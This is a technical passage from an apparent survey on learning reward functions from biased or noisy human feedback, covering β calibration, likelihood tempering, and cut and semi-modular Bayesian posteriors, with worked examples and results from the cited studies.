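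They also tested seven people, each of whom gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards. The researchers fitted β on four rewards and tested the learner on the fifth, for 35 trials in all. Demonstrating was deliberately hard because the controls ran at six steps a second and the agent kept sliding if the person pressed nothing. Fitting β reduced regret for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was clearest when the learner chose which type of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). If the tests treated all 35 trials as independent, these p-values overstate the evidence, because the trials came from only seven people.

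This kind of calibration measures how well people pursue a goal they are given. It would miss the problem with the aggressive driver, who might be very good at driving gently when instructed to, but drive more aggressively than they want their car to when driving freely. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty with their method's assumption that people can adopt a calibration reward on request. They suggest fitting β and the unknown reward together instead, but do not test this.

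### Is it safer to underestimate β?

Ghosal and colleagues advise designers to err on the low side when they cannot estimate β accurately, and they support this with simulations and three propositions. The advice seems to conflict with the 73% example, where a lower β made the error larger.

According to the first proposition, if a person always makes the best choice, the true reward maximises the likelihood whatever β the learner assumes. The proof assumes that no other reward could score the chosen option higher than the true reward does, but that doesn't follow from the option being the best one under the true reward. Suppose there are two features, the reward weights must form a vector of length one, and option A exceeds option B by 2 on the first feature and equals it on the second. If the true weights are (0.5, 0.87), the gap is 1 and an optimal person picks A every time. The weights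 (1, 0) double the gap and so make that choice more probable at every positive β. The true reward does always give an optimal person's choice at least as high a probability as any other option, but this is a weaker result than the proposition.

The second proposition is that the learner becomes more confident as the assumed β rises. At β = 0 the posterior equals the prior, and as β grows without limit, the posterior excludes every reward under which the person's choice was not the best. The proof covers only these two extremes.

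The third proposition concerns mistakes. If the person picks an option worth $d$ less than the best one, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most $e^{-\beta d}$. For a comparison with $d=1$, the probability is 0.27 at β = 1 and 0.007 at β = 5. Posterior probability shifts from the true reward to rewards that make the mistake look like a good choice, so a learner that assumes too high a β can become confident in the wrong reward. This is the strongest part of the argument, and a test with short-sighted demonstrations supports it. Raising the default β from 1 to 5 made the learner worse, and lowering it to 0.5 brought it closer to the fitted learner.

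The apparent conflict with the 73% example arises because Ghosal and colleagues restrict the four colour values to vectors of length one, so the learner can't respond to a lower β by making the whole reward larger. An individual gap can still grow if the learner shifts weight towards the features that distinguish the two options. In the two-feature example, a 73% win rate implies a weight of 0.5 on the first feature at β = 1. At β = 0.5, it implies a weight of 1, which forces the second feature's weight to zero under the same length limit. The limit reduces the exaggeration, but some of what remains becomes an error about which features matter.

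That error probably did little harm in their tests. Their random queries tend to spread the exaggeration across features, and the learner had only five answers. When β is small and the prior is uniform over directions, the average reward from a few comparisons is roughly β times a fixed vector. Halving β then halves the length of the average without changing its direction, and only the direction determines which behaviour is best.

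Ghosal and colleagues' other measure of error, the squared error of the inferred reward, fits this explanation. It rose when β = 1 was an underestimate, although regret did not. They attribute this to constant shifts, which can change the reward values without changing behaviour, but an average that is too short would have the same effect.

None of this protects a learner that combines the suspect comparisons with a trusted source, because the trusted source fixes a scale and an exaggerated gap can then override the trusted feedback. Underestimating β can also lead a learner to ask for the wrong kind of feedback. In one simulation, the true β was 10 for comparisons, 1 for stop signals and 0.1 for demonstrations, but the learner assumed a default of 1 for all three. Using the right values to choose queries mattered more than using them to interpret the answers, because the default made comparisons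 look less informative than they were. In another simulation, where the default of 10 was too high for every type of feedback and demonstrations were the most reliable, using the right values to interpret the answers mattered more.

The advice to err on the low side when setting the rationality coefficient therefore suits a learner with one feedback source, a reward of fixed size and queries that vary the features evenly. There is less reason to follow it when combining sources.

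### Estimating β from each input

A single β for each type of feedback treats all of a person's inputs alike. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) estimates β separately each time a person pushes a robot arm to correct its path. It addresses cases where the person cares about something that the robot's reward function leaves out. For example, someone might push the arm away from their body when the robot only tracks the arm's distance from the table. The push also changes that distance, and an ordinary learner would wrongly learn from the change.

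Their method looks at how efficient the push was. If the person wanted the arm closer to the table, they would push it straight down, so a mostly sideways push suggests some other purpose. Let $u$ be the push, $u^*$ the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and $k$ the number of dimensions of the push. The estimate is

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\left(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)},$$

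which is large when the person wasted little effort. From earlier recordings in which the researchers knew what people were trying to correct, the robot learns which values of $\hat\beta$ to expect when a correction concerns a feature it knows about and when it doesn't. It then computes the probability that the current correction concerns a known feature and multiplies its usual change to the reward weights by that probability.

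This last step is closer to tempering than to lowering β. With the normal prior and simplified likelihood that Bobu and colleagues use, raising the likelihood of one correction to a power η multiplies the change in the weights by η. Their $\hat\beta$ is therefore mainly evidence for how much to temper each correction.

Twelve people supplied the recordings by correcting a seven-jointed arm as it carried a cup. Each was asked to change the cup's angle or its distance from the table or from the person. The researchers then computed $\hat\beta$ as if the robot's model included only some of these features. The estimate was significantly higher when the model included the feature that the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). Corrections aimed at features outside the model still noticeably changed the ones in it, so a learner that trusted every correction would have inferred preferences that people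 didn't mean to express.

In a user study, 12 participants corrected the arm while it was learning, once with the new method and once with a learner that treated every correction as fully reliable. Regret was measured as the difference between the features of the actual path and those of the desired path. When the corrections concerned a feature outside the robot's reward function, regret was significantly lower with the new method (p = 0.001). When the reward function included the feature, regret did not differ significantly. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method, though they rated the two about equally on completing the task.

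The 2020 paper extends the idea to demonstrations. The robot starts with a uniform belief over 19 reward weight vectors and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and updates both together. Bobu and colleagues give every weight vector a length of one so that changes in its size can't offset changes in β. If no reward explains a demonstration well, the robot shifts most of its belief to low values of β. Since a person with β = 0 acts at random under every reward, the demonstration then has little effect on the robot's belief about the reward.

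In this test, 12 people guided the arm as it moved a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's reward function included efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. Bobu and colleagues tried four scenarios and judged the results from the shape of the posterior.

| What people aimed for | Did the robot know the feature? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stay away from the laptop | Yes | Ten of 12 demonstrations gave the right reward with a high β; all 12 together gave the right reward with a lower β |
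| Stay away from the person's body | No | Low β, with no reward clearly favoured |
| Stay away from the person's body, from another starting position | No | Some demonstrations also avoided the laptop, and one of these gave a high β for the laptop reward |
| Stay close to the table | Yes | A single demonstration was ambiguous; all 12 together favoured the right reward |

The third scenario is the most worrying for a designer who wants to use β to measure trust. The demonstrations fitted a wrong reward well because staying away from the person also happened to keep the cup away from the laptop. β was lower when fitted to all 12 demonstrations together, since some people had taken a path that ignored the laptop. More varied data can therefore help, but only if some of it lacks this coincidence.

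The problem was different in the fourth scenario, where the robot's reward function included the right feature. The mathematically best path lowered the cup to the table at once and kept it low, but most people lowered it gradually, which the robot treated as noise. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a reward function that lacks something people care about from a wrong model of how people act. Either can produce a low β, but fixing the first requires a new feature, while fixing the second requires a better model of the person.

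A consistent bias may also not lower the estimated β. The aggressive driver makes few random mistakes, and a reward for aggressive driving explains their behaviour very well. A learner that estimated β from the driver's demonstrations alone would assign a high β and give those demonstrations more weight.

The recent paper *Asking Smarter Questions* gives each feature its own β in each comparison and sets it to zero for features the person probably ignored. The answer then doesn't change the belief about those features' weights, but still informs the belief about the others. This avoids discarding good evidence along with bad, as a single tempering weight does.

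Setting β to zero also avoids the exaggerated gap, because the feature drops out of the likelihood. A reduced but nonzero β would bring the problem back for that feature, since only the product of β and the feature's weight affects the choice. The method also depends on knowing what the person attended to. If a feature assumed to be ignored influenced the answer, the learner would attribute its effect to the remaining features.

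In simulation, a prior based on which features the earlier teaching had covered well improved on standard preference learning by up to 30.8% when there were few queries. In a user study, that prior improved the learned reward, and so did explanations telling people which features to focus on. These gains come from the prior and the explanations, so they don't isolate the effect of varying β.

### Noise or a wrong model

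Whether to temper the likelihood or lower β depends on what is wrong with the source. Suppose that A is better than B by 2, but people choose so noisily that the right β is 0.5. They choose A 73% of the time, and a learner that assumes β = 1 infers a gap of 1. Tempering can't correct this, because the implied gap stays at 1 for every positive η and any amount of data. Lowering β to 0.5 gives the right answer. If people instead choose A 73% of the time because of a shared bias, the implied gap is already too large, and lowering β makes it larger. Tempering makes the gap easier to correct with data from the trusted source.

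A designer should therefore lower β when people make more random mistakes than the model assumes, and lower η when the model is wrong about what their choices mean. Neither Ghosal and colleagues nor Bobu and colleagues compared the two discounts directly, so this rule comes from the structure of the likelihoods, not from an experiment with reward learners.

Calibrating β on several known rewards can help distinguish the two faults. Random mistakes should produce roughly the same β for every reward. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, the fitted β varied a good deal between rewards for people who misjudged the chance of good outcomes, which suggests that the model of the person was wrong. A steady β is weaker evidence that the model is right, because β was also steady for extremely short-sighted people, even though the learner still did worse than the oracle.

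If a source has both faults, the learner can use $p(Y\mid\phi,\hat\beta)^{\eta}$, with $\hat\beta$ fitted on known rewards and η allowing for any remaining bias. The designer should set β first, because it determines how large a gap the suspect choices imply and therefore how far they disagree with the trusted source. If calibration is impossible and the designer can't tell which fault is present, tempering is the more cautious choice. For a single gap and a flat prior, tempering keeps the combined estimate between the values the two sources imply at the original β, whereas lowering β can push it outside that range.

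## Cutting the suspect source off, wholly or in part

A tempered learner still lets every suspect label move its belief about the reward a little. A cut stops this entirely. The learner infers the reward parameters φ from the trusted source alone, then uses the suspect source only to learn the source parameters θ, such as the size of the demonstrators' bias. Liu, Bayarri and Berger (2009) made the statistical case for this in *Modularization in Bayesian analysis*. Plummer (2015), in *Cuts in Bayesian graphical models*, gave the definition that most later work uses, and Jacob, Murray and colleagues (2017) examined when cutting improves predictions in *Better together?*

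### The feedback term

Suppose the trusted source $Z$ consists of comparisons and the suspect source $Y$ of driving demonstrations from people who drive more aggressively than they want to be driven. The comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model as before, and one simple model of the demonstrations adds a bias θ to the reward weights:

$$P(\xi\mid\phi,\theta)=\frac{\exp(\beta(\phi+\theta)\cdot f(\xi))}{\sum_{\xi'}\exp(\beta(\phi+\theta)\cdot f(\xi'))}.$$

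θ could instead be the demonstrator's planning horizon or rationality coefficient. It only has to be an unknown that appears in the demonstrations' likelihood and not in the comparisons'.

The pooled posterior for both unknowns splits into two factors:

$$p(\phi,\theta\mid Z,Y)=p(\phi\mid Z,Y)\,p(\theta\mid Y,\phi).$$

The second factor leaves out $Z$ because the comparisons have nothing to add about θ once φ is known. The first factor splits again:

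$$p(\phi\mid Z,Y)\;\propto\;p(\phi\mid Z)\,p(Y\mid\phi),\qquad p(Y\mid\phi)=\int p(Y\mid\phi,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid\phi)\,d\theta.$$

Nott and colleagues call $p(Y\mid\phi)$ the feedback term. It is the probability of the demonstrations if φ were the true reward weights, averaged over all the biases that the prior allows. The demonstrations affect the belief about φ only through this term, and the cut posterior removes it:

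$$p_{\text{cut}}(\phi,\theta\mid Z,Y)=p(\phi\mid Z)\,p(\theta\mid Y,\phi).$$

Information still flows from φ to θ, but not back. Some of the first uses of this cut were in drug research, as Chakraborty, Nott and colleagues (2022) explain in *Modularized Bayesian analyses and cutting feedback in likelihood-free inference*. One model describes how the concentration of a drug in the blood changes over time, and a second describes the drug's effect on the body. The effect model is often hard to get right, and in an ordinary analysis the concentration parameters shift to compensate for its errors. A reward learner that pools its sources has the same problem when φ shifts to explain demonstrations that the bias model explains badly.

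Of all joint distributions that block the feedback by keeping $p(\phi\mid Z)$ as the marginal for φ, the cut posterior is the closest to the pooled posterior in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence of any joint distribution from the pooled posterior is the divergence between their marginals for φ, plus the average divergence between their conditionals for θ given φ. Keeping $p(\phi\mid Z)$ fixes the first term, and the second is zero only when the learner infers θ from $Y$ and φ by Bayes' rule, as the cut posterior does. Liu and Goudie (2024), in *A General Framework for Cutting Feedback within Modularised Bayesian Inference*, prove a version of this result for a much wider class of models.

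### When cutting is the same as discarding

Cutting the suspect source leaves the belief about φ at $p(\phi\mid Z)$, as if nobody had collected the demonstrations. A learner that needs only the reward can therefore discard the source and skip the extra computation.

The cut posterior is worth computing when θ matters as well as φ. A self-driving car should drive according to φ, but it must also predict the human drivers around it, whose behaviour depends on φ + θ. A designer may want to know how biased the demonstrations are before paying for more of them. If the same people later demonstrate a new task for which there are no comparisons, the learner could use its belief about θ to correct those demonstrations, as long as the bias carries over.

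The pooled posterior also gives an estimate of θ, but a wrong model of the demonstrations can distort that estimate. Frazier and Nott (2022) warn in *Cutting feedback and modularized analyses in generalized Bayesian inference* that the suspect source's parameters may lose their useful interpretation if φ no longer has its intended meaning. For example, if φ absorbs part of the drivers' aggression, θ measures only the rest.

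### The example with an unknown bias

In the one-weight example, the true φ is 0, every suspect reading is too high by 1, and the precision is 6.25 for the trusted source and 50 for the suspect one. The designer gives the bias θ a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The real bias is two prior standard deviations from zero, so the designer has been too optimistic.

Under the cut, φ is 0 ± 0.40 (estimate ± one standard deviation). For any given φ, the suspect readings put θ at 1 − φ with precision 50, and the prior puts it at 0 with precision 4. The two combine to give

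$$\theta\mid Y,\phi\;\sim\;N\!\left(\tfrac{50}{54}(1-\phi),\;\tfrac{1}{54}\right).$$

Averaging over φ gives a mean of 0.93 and a variance of $1/54+(50/54)^2\times0.16\approx0.156$, which is a standard deviation of 0.39.

In the pooled posterior, the feedback term is a normal curve in φ, centred at 1. Its variance of 0.27 is the prior variance of the bias, 0.25, plus the variance of the suspect mean, 0.02. The estimate of φ is then

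$$\frac{1/0.27}{6.25+1/0.27}\approx 0.37.$$

| | Reward weight φ (truth 0) | Bias θ (truth 1) | Mean squared error of φ | Mean squared error of θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.37 ± 0.32 | 0.58 ± 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Cut | 0 ± 0.40 | 0.93 ± 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The two sources disagree by 1. The pooled learner attributes 0.37 of this to the reward and 0.58 to the bias, because its prior makes a bias as large as 1 unlikely. The cut learner attributes nearly all of it to the bias.

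Most of the cut learner's uncertainty about θ comes from its uncertainty about φ. If it had fixed φ at its best estimate of 0 and then fitted the bias, its estimate would have been 0.93 ± 0.14, an interval nearly three times too narrow. Training a reward function, freezing it and then fitting the demonstrators' bias therefore differs from computing a cut posterior, although information flows in only one direction in both.

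The errors in φ and θ also largely cancel when the two are added. Their correlation under the cut is −0.94, and the learner estimates the sum to within ±0.14. It can therefore predict quite accurately how people will drive without determining precisely how much of that behaviour reflects what they want.

### What a cut gains and costs

The main advantage of a cut is that the belief about φ no longer depends on the prior for the bias. In the first section, the pooled estimate of φ was 0.14 when that prior's standard deviation was 1 and 0.84 when it was 0.1, whereas the cut gives 0 in both cases.

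The cut loses the information that the suspect source could have added. The loss is small when the bias is very uncertain, as Liu, Bayarri and Berger pointed out, because even unlimited biased data cannot separate φ from θ. In the example, 50 suspect readings reduce the standard deviation of φ from 0.40 to 0.32, and an infinite number would reduce it only to 0.31. If the designer had used a prior standard deviation of 1, which suits the real bias, pooling would have done slightly better than the cut.

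Cutting off the suspect source loses much more accuracy when trusted data are scarce. With two trusted readings instead of 25, the mean squared error is 2.0 for cutting and 0.82 for pooling, despite pooling's overoptimistic prior. Cutting does better on average only when there are nine or more trusted readings. A designer with only a handful of reliable comparisons may therefore do better to use a biased source as well.

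A cut also doesn't correct a bad prior on φ. Tan, Nott and Frazier (2025), in *Optimization-centric Cutting Feedback for Semiparametric Models*, simulated 1,000 datasets, each with 20 trusted readings and 1,000 suspect ones. The true φ and the true bias were both 5, but the prior for the bias had mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They tried a vague prior for φ and a confident, wrong one centred at 10 with standard deviation 1.

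| | 95% intervals containing the true φ | Root mean squared error of φ |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, vague prior | 81% | 0.32 |
| Cut, vague prior | 94% | 0.23 |
| Pooled, wrong prior | 43% | 0.50 |
| Cut, wrong prior | 81% | 0.32 |

Cutting helped in both cases, but with the wrong prior the intervals were still too narrow or in the wrong place. This matters for reward learners because a cut leaves less data for estimating φ, so the prior on the reward has more influence.

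Tan and colleagues reduce the prior's influence by changing the generalized Bayes objective. They penalise movement away from the prior with the Rényi divergence instead of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The Rényi divergence has an adjustable order α and approaches the Kullback–Leibler divergence as α approaches 1. With the wrong prior and α = 0.05, the average error in φ fell from 0.24 to 0.07. The 95% intervals then contained the true value in essentially every dataset, so they were wider than necessary.

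### Sampling from a cut posterior

The normal example has a formula, but a learner that works with choices usually has to sample. The standard tool is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through the parameter values that visits each region in proportion to its probability. It needs only ratios of probabilities, so unknown constants cancel. The cut posterior contains a quantity that does not cancel:

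$$p_{\text{cut}}(\phi,\theta\mid Z,Y)\;\propto\;p(\phi)\,p(Z\mid\phi)\,\frac{p(\theta\mid\phi)\,p(Y\mid\phi,\theta)}{p(Y\mid\phi)}.$$

The denominator is the feedback term, which the cut has to divide out. It changes with φ, and computing it requires integrating over every possible θ at each step of the walk.

WinBUGS and OpenBUGS, two early programs with a cut function, were designed to avoid the integral. They alternated between updating φ without using $Y$ and updating θ given the current φ. This works if the program can draw θ exactly. Frazier and Nott report Plummer's finding that if the program takes approximate steps instead, the final distribution can depend on how it proposes them. This happens because θ moves only part of the way towards its correct distribution before φ changes again.

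Nested MCMC solves this by giving θ time to catch up:

1. Draw many values of φ from $p(\phi\mid Z)$ with ordinary MCMC.
2. For each one, hold φ fixed and run a separate chain for θ until it has forgotten its starting point. The feedback term is constant while φ is fixed, so it cancels.
3. Keep the last θ from each chain and pair it with its φ.

The pairs are approximate draws from the cut posterior, and the approximation improves as both sets of chains get longer. Carmona and Nicholls estimate that, with careful thinning of the first set of draws, a similar procedure should typically take about ten times as much computation as ordinary MCMC.

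This sampling could require more computation when a reward learner uses demonstrations. With 1,000 draws of φ and 100 steps for each inner chain, the learner must evaluate the demonstrations' likelihood 100,000 times, and each evaluation may involve solving a planning problem to compute the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. But the inner chains are independent, so the learner can run them in parallel.

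A small problem doesn't need MCMC. On a grid as small as the one in Bobu and colleagues' 2020 experiment, a cut that treats β as the source parameter needs only 171 evaluations of the demonstrations' likelihood, one for each pairing of a reward vector with a value of β. For each reward vector, the learner multiplies the likelihood at each value of β by the prior on β, rescales the products to sum to one, and then weights them by the vector's posterior probability given the trusted source alone.

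The inner chains can also be shortened. Jacob and co-workers run pairs of chains that share their random numbers until they meet. The differences between the chains before they meet correct for stopping early, so an average over many short runs is right in expectation. Plummer proposed a tempered method that moves θ gradually as φ changes.

Suppose a robot learns as it goes and stores its belief as weighted pairs of φ and θ. When a new comparison arrives, it can multiply each pair's weight by the comparison's likelihood as usual. When a new demonstration arrives, it also has to rescale the weights so that the total for each φ stays the same. Otherwise, values of φ that explain the demonstration well would gain weight, which the cut is meant to prevent. Rescaling requires several values of θ for every φ, whereas nested MCMC keeps only one.

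### Neural approximations

Variational methods replace sampling with optimisation, by searching a family of distributions for the one closest to the target. Earlier versions for cut posteriors needed access to the trusted data and their model, or at least to a fitted approximation. Song, Pramanik and Datta (2025), in *Neural Variational Cut Posteriors without Upstream Data*, need only a set of draws $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_N$ from the first stage. Their method, NeVI-Cut, trains a neural network that takes φ and some random noise and returns a value of θ. If $q(\theta\mid\phi)$ is the distribution of these values, the training loss is

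$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta\mid\phi_i)\,\|\,p(\theta\mid\phi_i,Y)\big).$$

The feedback term adds only a constant to this loss, whatever $q$ is, so training can ignore it.

Song and colleagues tested NeVI-Cut on four real datasets. It saved the most time in a study of air pollution and deaths from heart disease in California, where the second stage had 2,737 unknowns. Nested MCMC took 330 hours and NeVI-Cut took 35, with nearly identical results. A simpler version that allowed only normal and log-normal distributions finished in under two hours but understated the uncertainty. In a study of causes of death among children in Mozambique, many of the cut posteriors were skewed or had several peaks. NeVI-Cut reproduced these shapes, unlike the simpler versions, but saved only a few minutes per run.

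A reward-learning team that cannot share its comparisons, perhaps for privacy reasons, could publish draws from its reward posterior instead. Another team could then use those draws alone to study the biases of its own demonstrators.

Some models of people are easy to simulate, but their likelihoods can't be computed. Chakraborty and colleagues handle such models by drawing many parameter values from the prior, simulating data from each and reducing the data to a few summaries. They then fit a mixture of normal distributions to the parameters and summaries together. The mixture gives formulas for both factors of the cut posterior, so the learner can draw φ and then θ directly. The fit is reliable only with few summaries, and long demonstrations may be hard to reduce that far.

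### Letting part of the feedback through

Instead of choosing between the cut and the pooled posterior, a learner can use something in between. Carmona and Nicholls's semi-modular posterior does this in two stages. In the first, the learner computes a power posterior for φ and a temporary copy of the source parameters, $\tilde\theta$:

$$p_{\eta}(\phi,\tilde\theta\mid Z,Y)\;\propto\;p(\phi,\tilde\theta)\,p(Z\mid\phi)\,p(Y\mid\phi,\tilde\theta)^{\eta}.$$

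It keeps φ and throws $\tilde\theta$ away. In the second stage, it learns θ again from the suspect data at full weight, given φ:

$$p_{\text{smi},\eta}(\phi,\theta\mid Z,Y)=p_{\eta}(\phi\mid Z,Y)\,p(\theta\mid Y,\phi).$$

Setting η = 0 gives the cut posterior, and setting η = 1 gives the pooled one. The suspect data appear in both stages, but the second stage doesn't change the belief about φ, so the data don't count twice towards the reward. Carmona and Nicholls note that a learner interested only in φ can stop after the first stage, because the power posterior already gives the same answer.

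The second stage greatly affects θ. In the example, the mean squared error of φ is lowest at η ≈ 0.026, where the two methods compare as follows.

| | Reward weight φ (truth 0) | Bias θ (truth 1) | Predicted mean of suspect readings (truth 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power posterior | 0.14 ± 0.37 | 0.21 ± 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Semi-modular posterior | 0.14 ± 0.37 | 0.80 ± 0.37 | 0.94 |

At this setting, the power posterior gives the 50 suspect readings little more weight in total than one full reading. That is sensible for learning φ, but it leaves θ close to its prior, and the power posterior predicts the suspect readings badly. The semi-modular posterior uses all 50 readings to learn θ.

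In this example, the weight η has little effect on φ until it is very low. Halving η from 1 to 0.5 moves the estimate only from 0.37 to 0.36, because tempering doubles the variance of the suspect mean from 0.02 to 0.04 but leaves the prior variance of the bias at 0.25, which already accounts for most of the discount. The semi-modular posterior has a lower error for φ than the cut posterior only when η is below about 0.11. A designer who tries several weights for a model with its own bias parameter should therefore include plenty of values near zero.

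Frazier and Nott also allow the second stage to have its own weight. Lowering it makes the estimate of θ depend less on the suspect data and more on the prior, without affecting φ. This makes sense if the model understates the demonstrators' random noise. In the example, a second-stage weight of 0.1 under the cut would lower the estimated bias from 0.93 to 0.56.

Like tempering, the cut and semi-modular posteriors are coherent in the sense of Bissiri and colleagues. Carmona and Nicholls prove this by writing the cut as generalized Bayes with the loss

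$$-\log p(Z\mid\phi)-\log p(Y\mid\phi,\theta)+\log p(Y\mid\phi),$$

where the last term cancels the feedback.

### How the semi-modular posterior performed

Carmona and Nicholls simulated 1,000 datasets with the same sample sizes, noise, bias and prior as in the example. Averaged over the datasets, an intermediate weight gave better predictions of new data and more accurate estimates of both φ and θ than either the cut or the pooled posterior. The best weight was strictly between 0 and 1 in 36% of datasets. With the best weight, the semi-modular estimate of φ had a smaller squared error than the cut estimate in 46% of datasets, the same error in 53.8% and a larger one in 0.2%. The cut beat the pooled posterior in 61.7%.

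It almost never did worse than the cut posterior, but the earlier formula for the best weight shows that the gain for φ is modest when the bias is this large. Carmona and Nicholls could also score predictions against the true distribution, because they had simulated the data. A reward learner has to estimate those scores from the feedback it has, so it could do worse than the cut posterior more often.

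Their second test used archaeological data from the first cities of Mesopotamia to examine whether farmers around larger settlements used less manure. About half of the manure levels were missing, and the researchers doubted the model linking them to settlement size. The manure levels corresponded to φ and the effect of settlement size to θ. The model's estimated accuracy in predicting new data was highest at η = 0.82, close to full pooling. At that weight, the odds that larger settlements used less manure were 117 to 1, compared with 5.5 to 1 under the cut and even odds under the prior.

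The cut gave weaker evidence because of an effect called dilution. Without feedback, the learner fills in the missing manure levels less accurately, and the added noise hides part of their relationship with settlement size. Dilution didn't happen in the one-weight example, where φ and θ add together.

Dilution could affect a reward learner that uses a cut to estimate a demonstrator's rationality coefficient β, which multiplies the reward. If there are few comparisons, many of the rewards drawn from $p(\phi\mid Z)$ will rank the options wrongly. The demonstrator's sensible choices then look like mistakes, and the estimate of β is too low. If half the variation in the drawn reward gaps is error and the gaps are small, the estimate falls to roughly half the true value. Letting the demonstrations partly influence φ would improve the draws and reduce the dilution, but could bring the demonstrator's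 bias into the reward.

### More than two sources

A reward learner may have several suspect sources. If each has its own parameters, the cut extends easily. With demonstrations $Y_1$ and physical corrections $Y_2$, it becomes

$$p(\phi\mid Z)\,p(\theta_1\mid Y_1,\phi)\,p(\theta_2\mid Y_2,\phi),$$

and the learner can compute the last two factors separately. A semi-modular version can give each source its own weight.

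The order matters when suspect sources share a parameter. A person's short planning horizon, for example, might affect both their demonstrations and their corrections. The designer then has to decide whether both sources should be used to estimate the horizon, or whether the learner should estimate it from the demonstrations alone and pass the estimate to the model of the corrections. The second choice cuts the feedback twice, first from the demonstrations to the reward and then from the corrections to the horizon.

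Liu and Goudie give a general procedure for such cases. The designer divides the observed data into two groups. Each group, together with the unknowns and other data needed to analyse it separately, forms a module, and the two modules may overlap. The designer then decides which module takes priority and cuts off the other's influence on it. To handle any number of modules, the designer can split one in two and repeat the process. In their running example, a large health study records only a stand-in for each person's exposure to a hazard, while a small, more careful study records the exposure itself. The small study can take priority in learning how the stand-in relates to the real exposure. A reward learner could similarly give a few carefully supervised feedback sessions priority over a much larger set of ordinary ones.

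A cut can also separate information within a single dataset. Nott and colleagues simulated 100 groups of ten observations and analyzed them with a model in which the group averages follow a normal distribution around zero. One group's true average was 10, far outside the expected range, which distorted the ordinary estimate of how noisy that group's observations were. A cut that estimated each group's noise only from the spread within the group was more accurate. A reward learner could similarly judge a person's reliability from how consistently they answer repeated questions, so that unusual tastes alone would not make them look unreliable.

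The tests of cut and semi-modular posteriors described above used simulated readings or data from fields such as archaeology and public health. None involved a reward learner, so the case for using these methods in reward learning rests on argument. The closest parallel among the reward-learning experiments is Ghosal and colleagues' calibration of β on known rewards. Their learner estimates β first, and later answers about the unknown reward don't change it, so information flows only from the source parameter to the reward. But the learner passes on a single value of β rather than a distribution, so it ignores the uncertainty that a cut posterior would include.

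## Choosing the weight from held-out data, calibration and checks

The formula for the best weight depends on the suspect source's bias, which the designer doesn't know. The designer can't get around this by treating η as another unknown and picking the value that makes the feedback most probable. Every answer to a comparison has a probability below one, and raising that probability to a smaller power makes it larger, so the tempered likelihood always peaks at η = 0, however good the source is. With direct readings, the result depends on the units, because a probability density can exceed one. If the readings are precise enough in the chosen units, the tempered likelihood grows without limit as η rises.

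Rescaling the tempered likelihood into a proper distribution removes this problem but creates another. For normal readings, the rescaled likelihood has variance σ²/η, so fitting η amounts to fitting the noise level. In the one-weight example, every suspect reading is too high by 1 and the best weight is about 0.02, but the fitted weight is 0.99. The suspect readings scatter around their own mean exactly as the model predicts, and the shared bias is fitted as a little extra noise in each reading. Carmona and Nicholls therefore choose η using a criterion outside the Bayesian update, such as predictive loss on test data. Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference*, note that the available criteria reflect different goals. Most were designed for a single source, and several can't detect a shared bias.

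### Predicting new feedback

Carmona and Nicholls score each weight by its expected log predictive density, the average log-probability that the learner would give to new data. Computing this exactly would require the true distribution, so they estimate it on a grid of weights in two ways. Leave-one-out cross-validation fits the learner to all but one data point, records the log-probability of the omitted point, and repeats this for every point. WAIC, the widely applicable information criterion, needs only one fit per weight. It starts with the log-probability of the observed data under that fit and subtracts a penalty for how much each point's log-likelihood varies across posterior draws.

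The two estimates agreed well in their examples, and WAIC took much less computation. But Zafar and Nicholls (2024), in *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*, could not use WAIC for their model of how word meanings change over time, because it estimated the model's predictive accuracy badly.

"New data" can mean new trusted data, new suspect data or both, and the difference matters in a study of cervical cancer. In each of 13 countries, a survey recorded how many women carried high-risk human papillomavirus (HPV), and a second dataset recorded cases of cervical cancer. The model gives each country an infection rate $\phi_i$, which determines the survey counts, and assumes that the logarithm of the cancer rate is linear in the infection rate, $\theta_1+\theta_2\phi_i$. Frazier and Nott (2023), in *Posterior risk of modular and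 semi-modular Bayesian inference*, explain that the cancer model is misspecified and gives misleading information about the infection rates. The survey is therefore the trusted source and the cancer data the suspect one.

Carmona and Nicholls scored the semi-modular posterior on each dataset separately. The best weight η was 0 (the full cut) for predicting survey counts and 1 (full pooling) for predicting cancer counts. They attribute the second result to the reliable survey data helping to correct the cancer model. But the survey data also inform that model at η = 0, so this doesn't explain why pooling did better. A more likely reason is that pooling lets each country's infection rate shift until its cancer count lies near the fitted line, which improves predictions of further cancer counts in the same countries but makes the infection rates wrong.

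The one-weight example behaves in the same way. If the designer scores the estimate by its squared error on new trusted readings, the best weight is 0.02. On new suspect readings it is 7.25, so a grid that stops at 1 would select 1. If the score covers new readings from both sources in their original proportions and divides each squared error by the noise variance, the best weight is exactly 1, because the pooled estimate best fits both sources together.

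A reward learner should therefore score weights on held-out trusted feedback alone. Scoring them on how well they predict an aggressive driver's choices would favour weights that put the aggression into φ, though predicting those choices is a reasonable goal for other purposes. Where the designer can measure regret, for instance in a simulator with known rewards, regret is a better score than held-out log-probability, because log-probability penalises every error in the predicted choices, including errors that would never change what the agent does. Frazier and Nott note more generally that the weight can be chosen using a loss that reflects the purpose of the analysis.

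### SafeBayes

Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) proposed SafeBayes, which scores a weight by how well the learner predicts each observation from the earlier ones. In the form that Wu and Martin give, it picks

$$\hat\eta=\arg\min_\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim p_\eta(\cdot\mid Y_1,\dots,Y_{i-1})}\big[-\log p(Y_i\mid\phi)\big].$$

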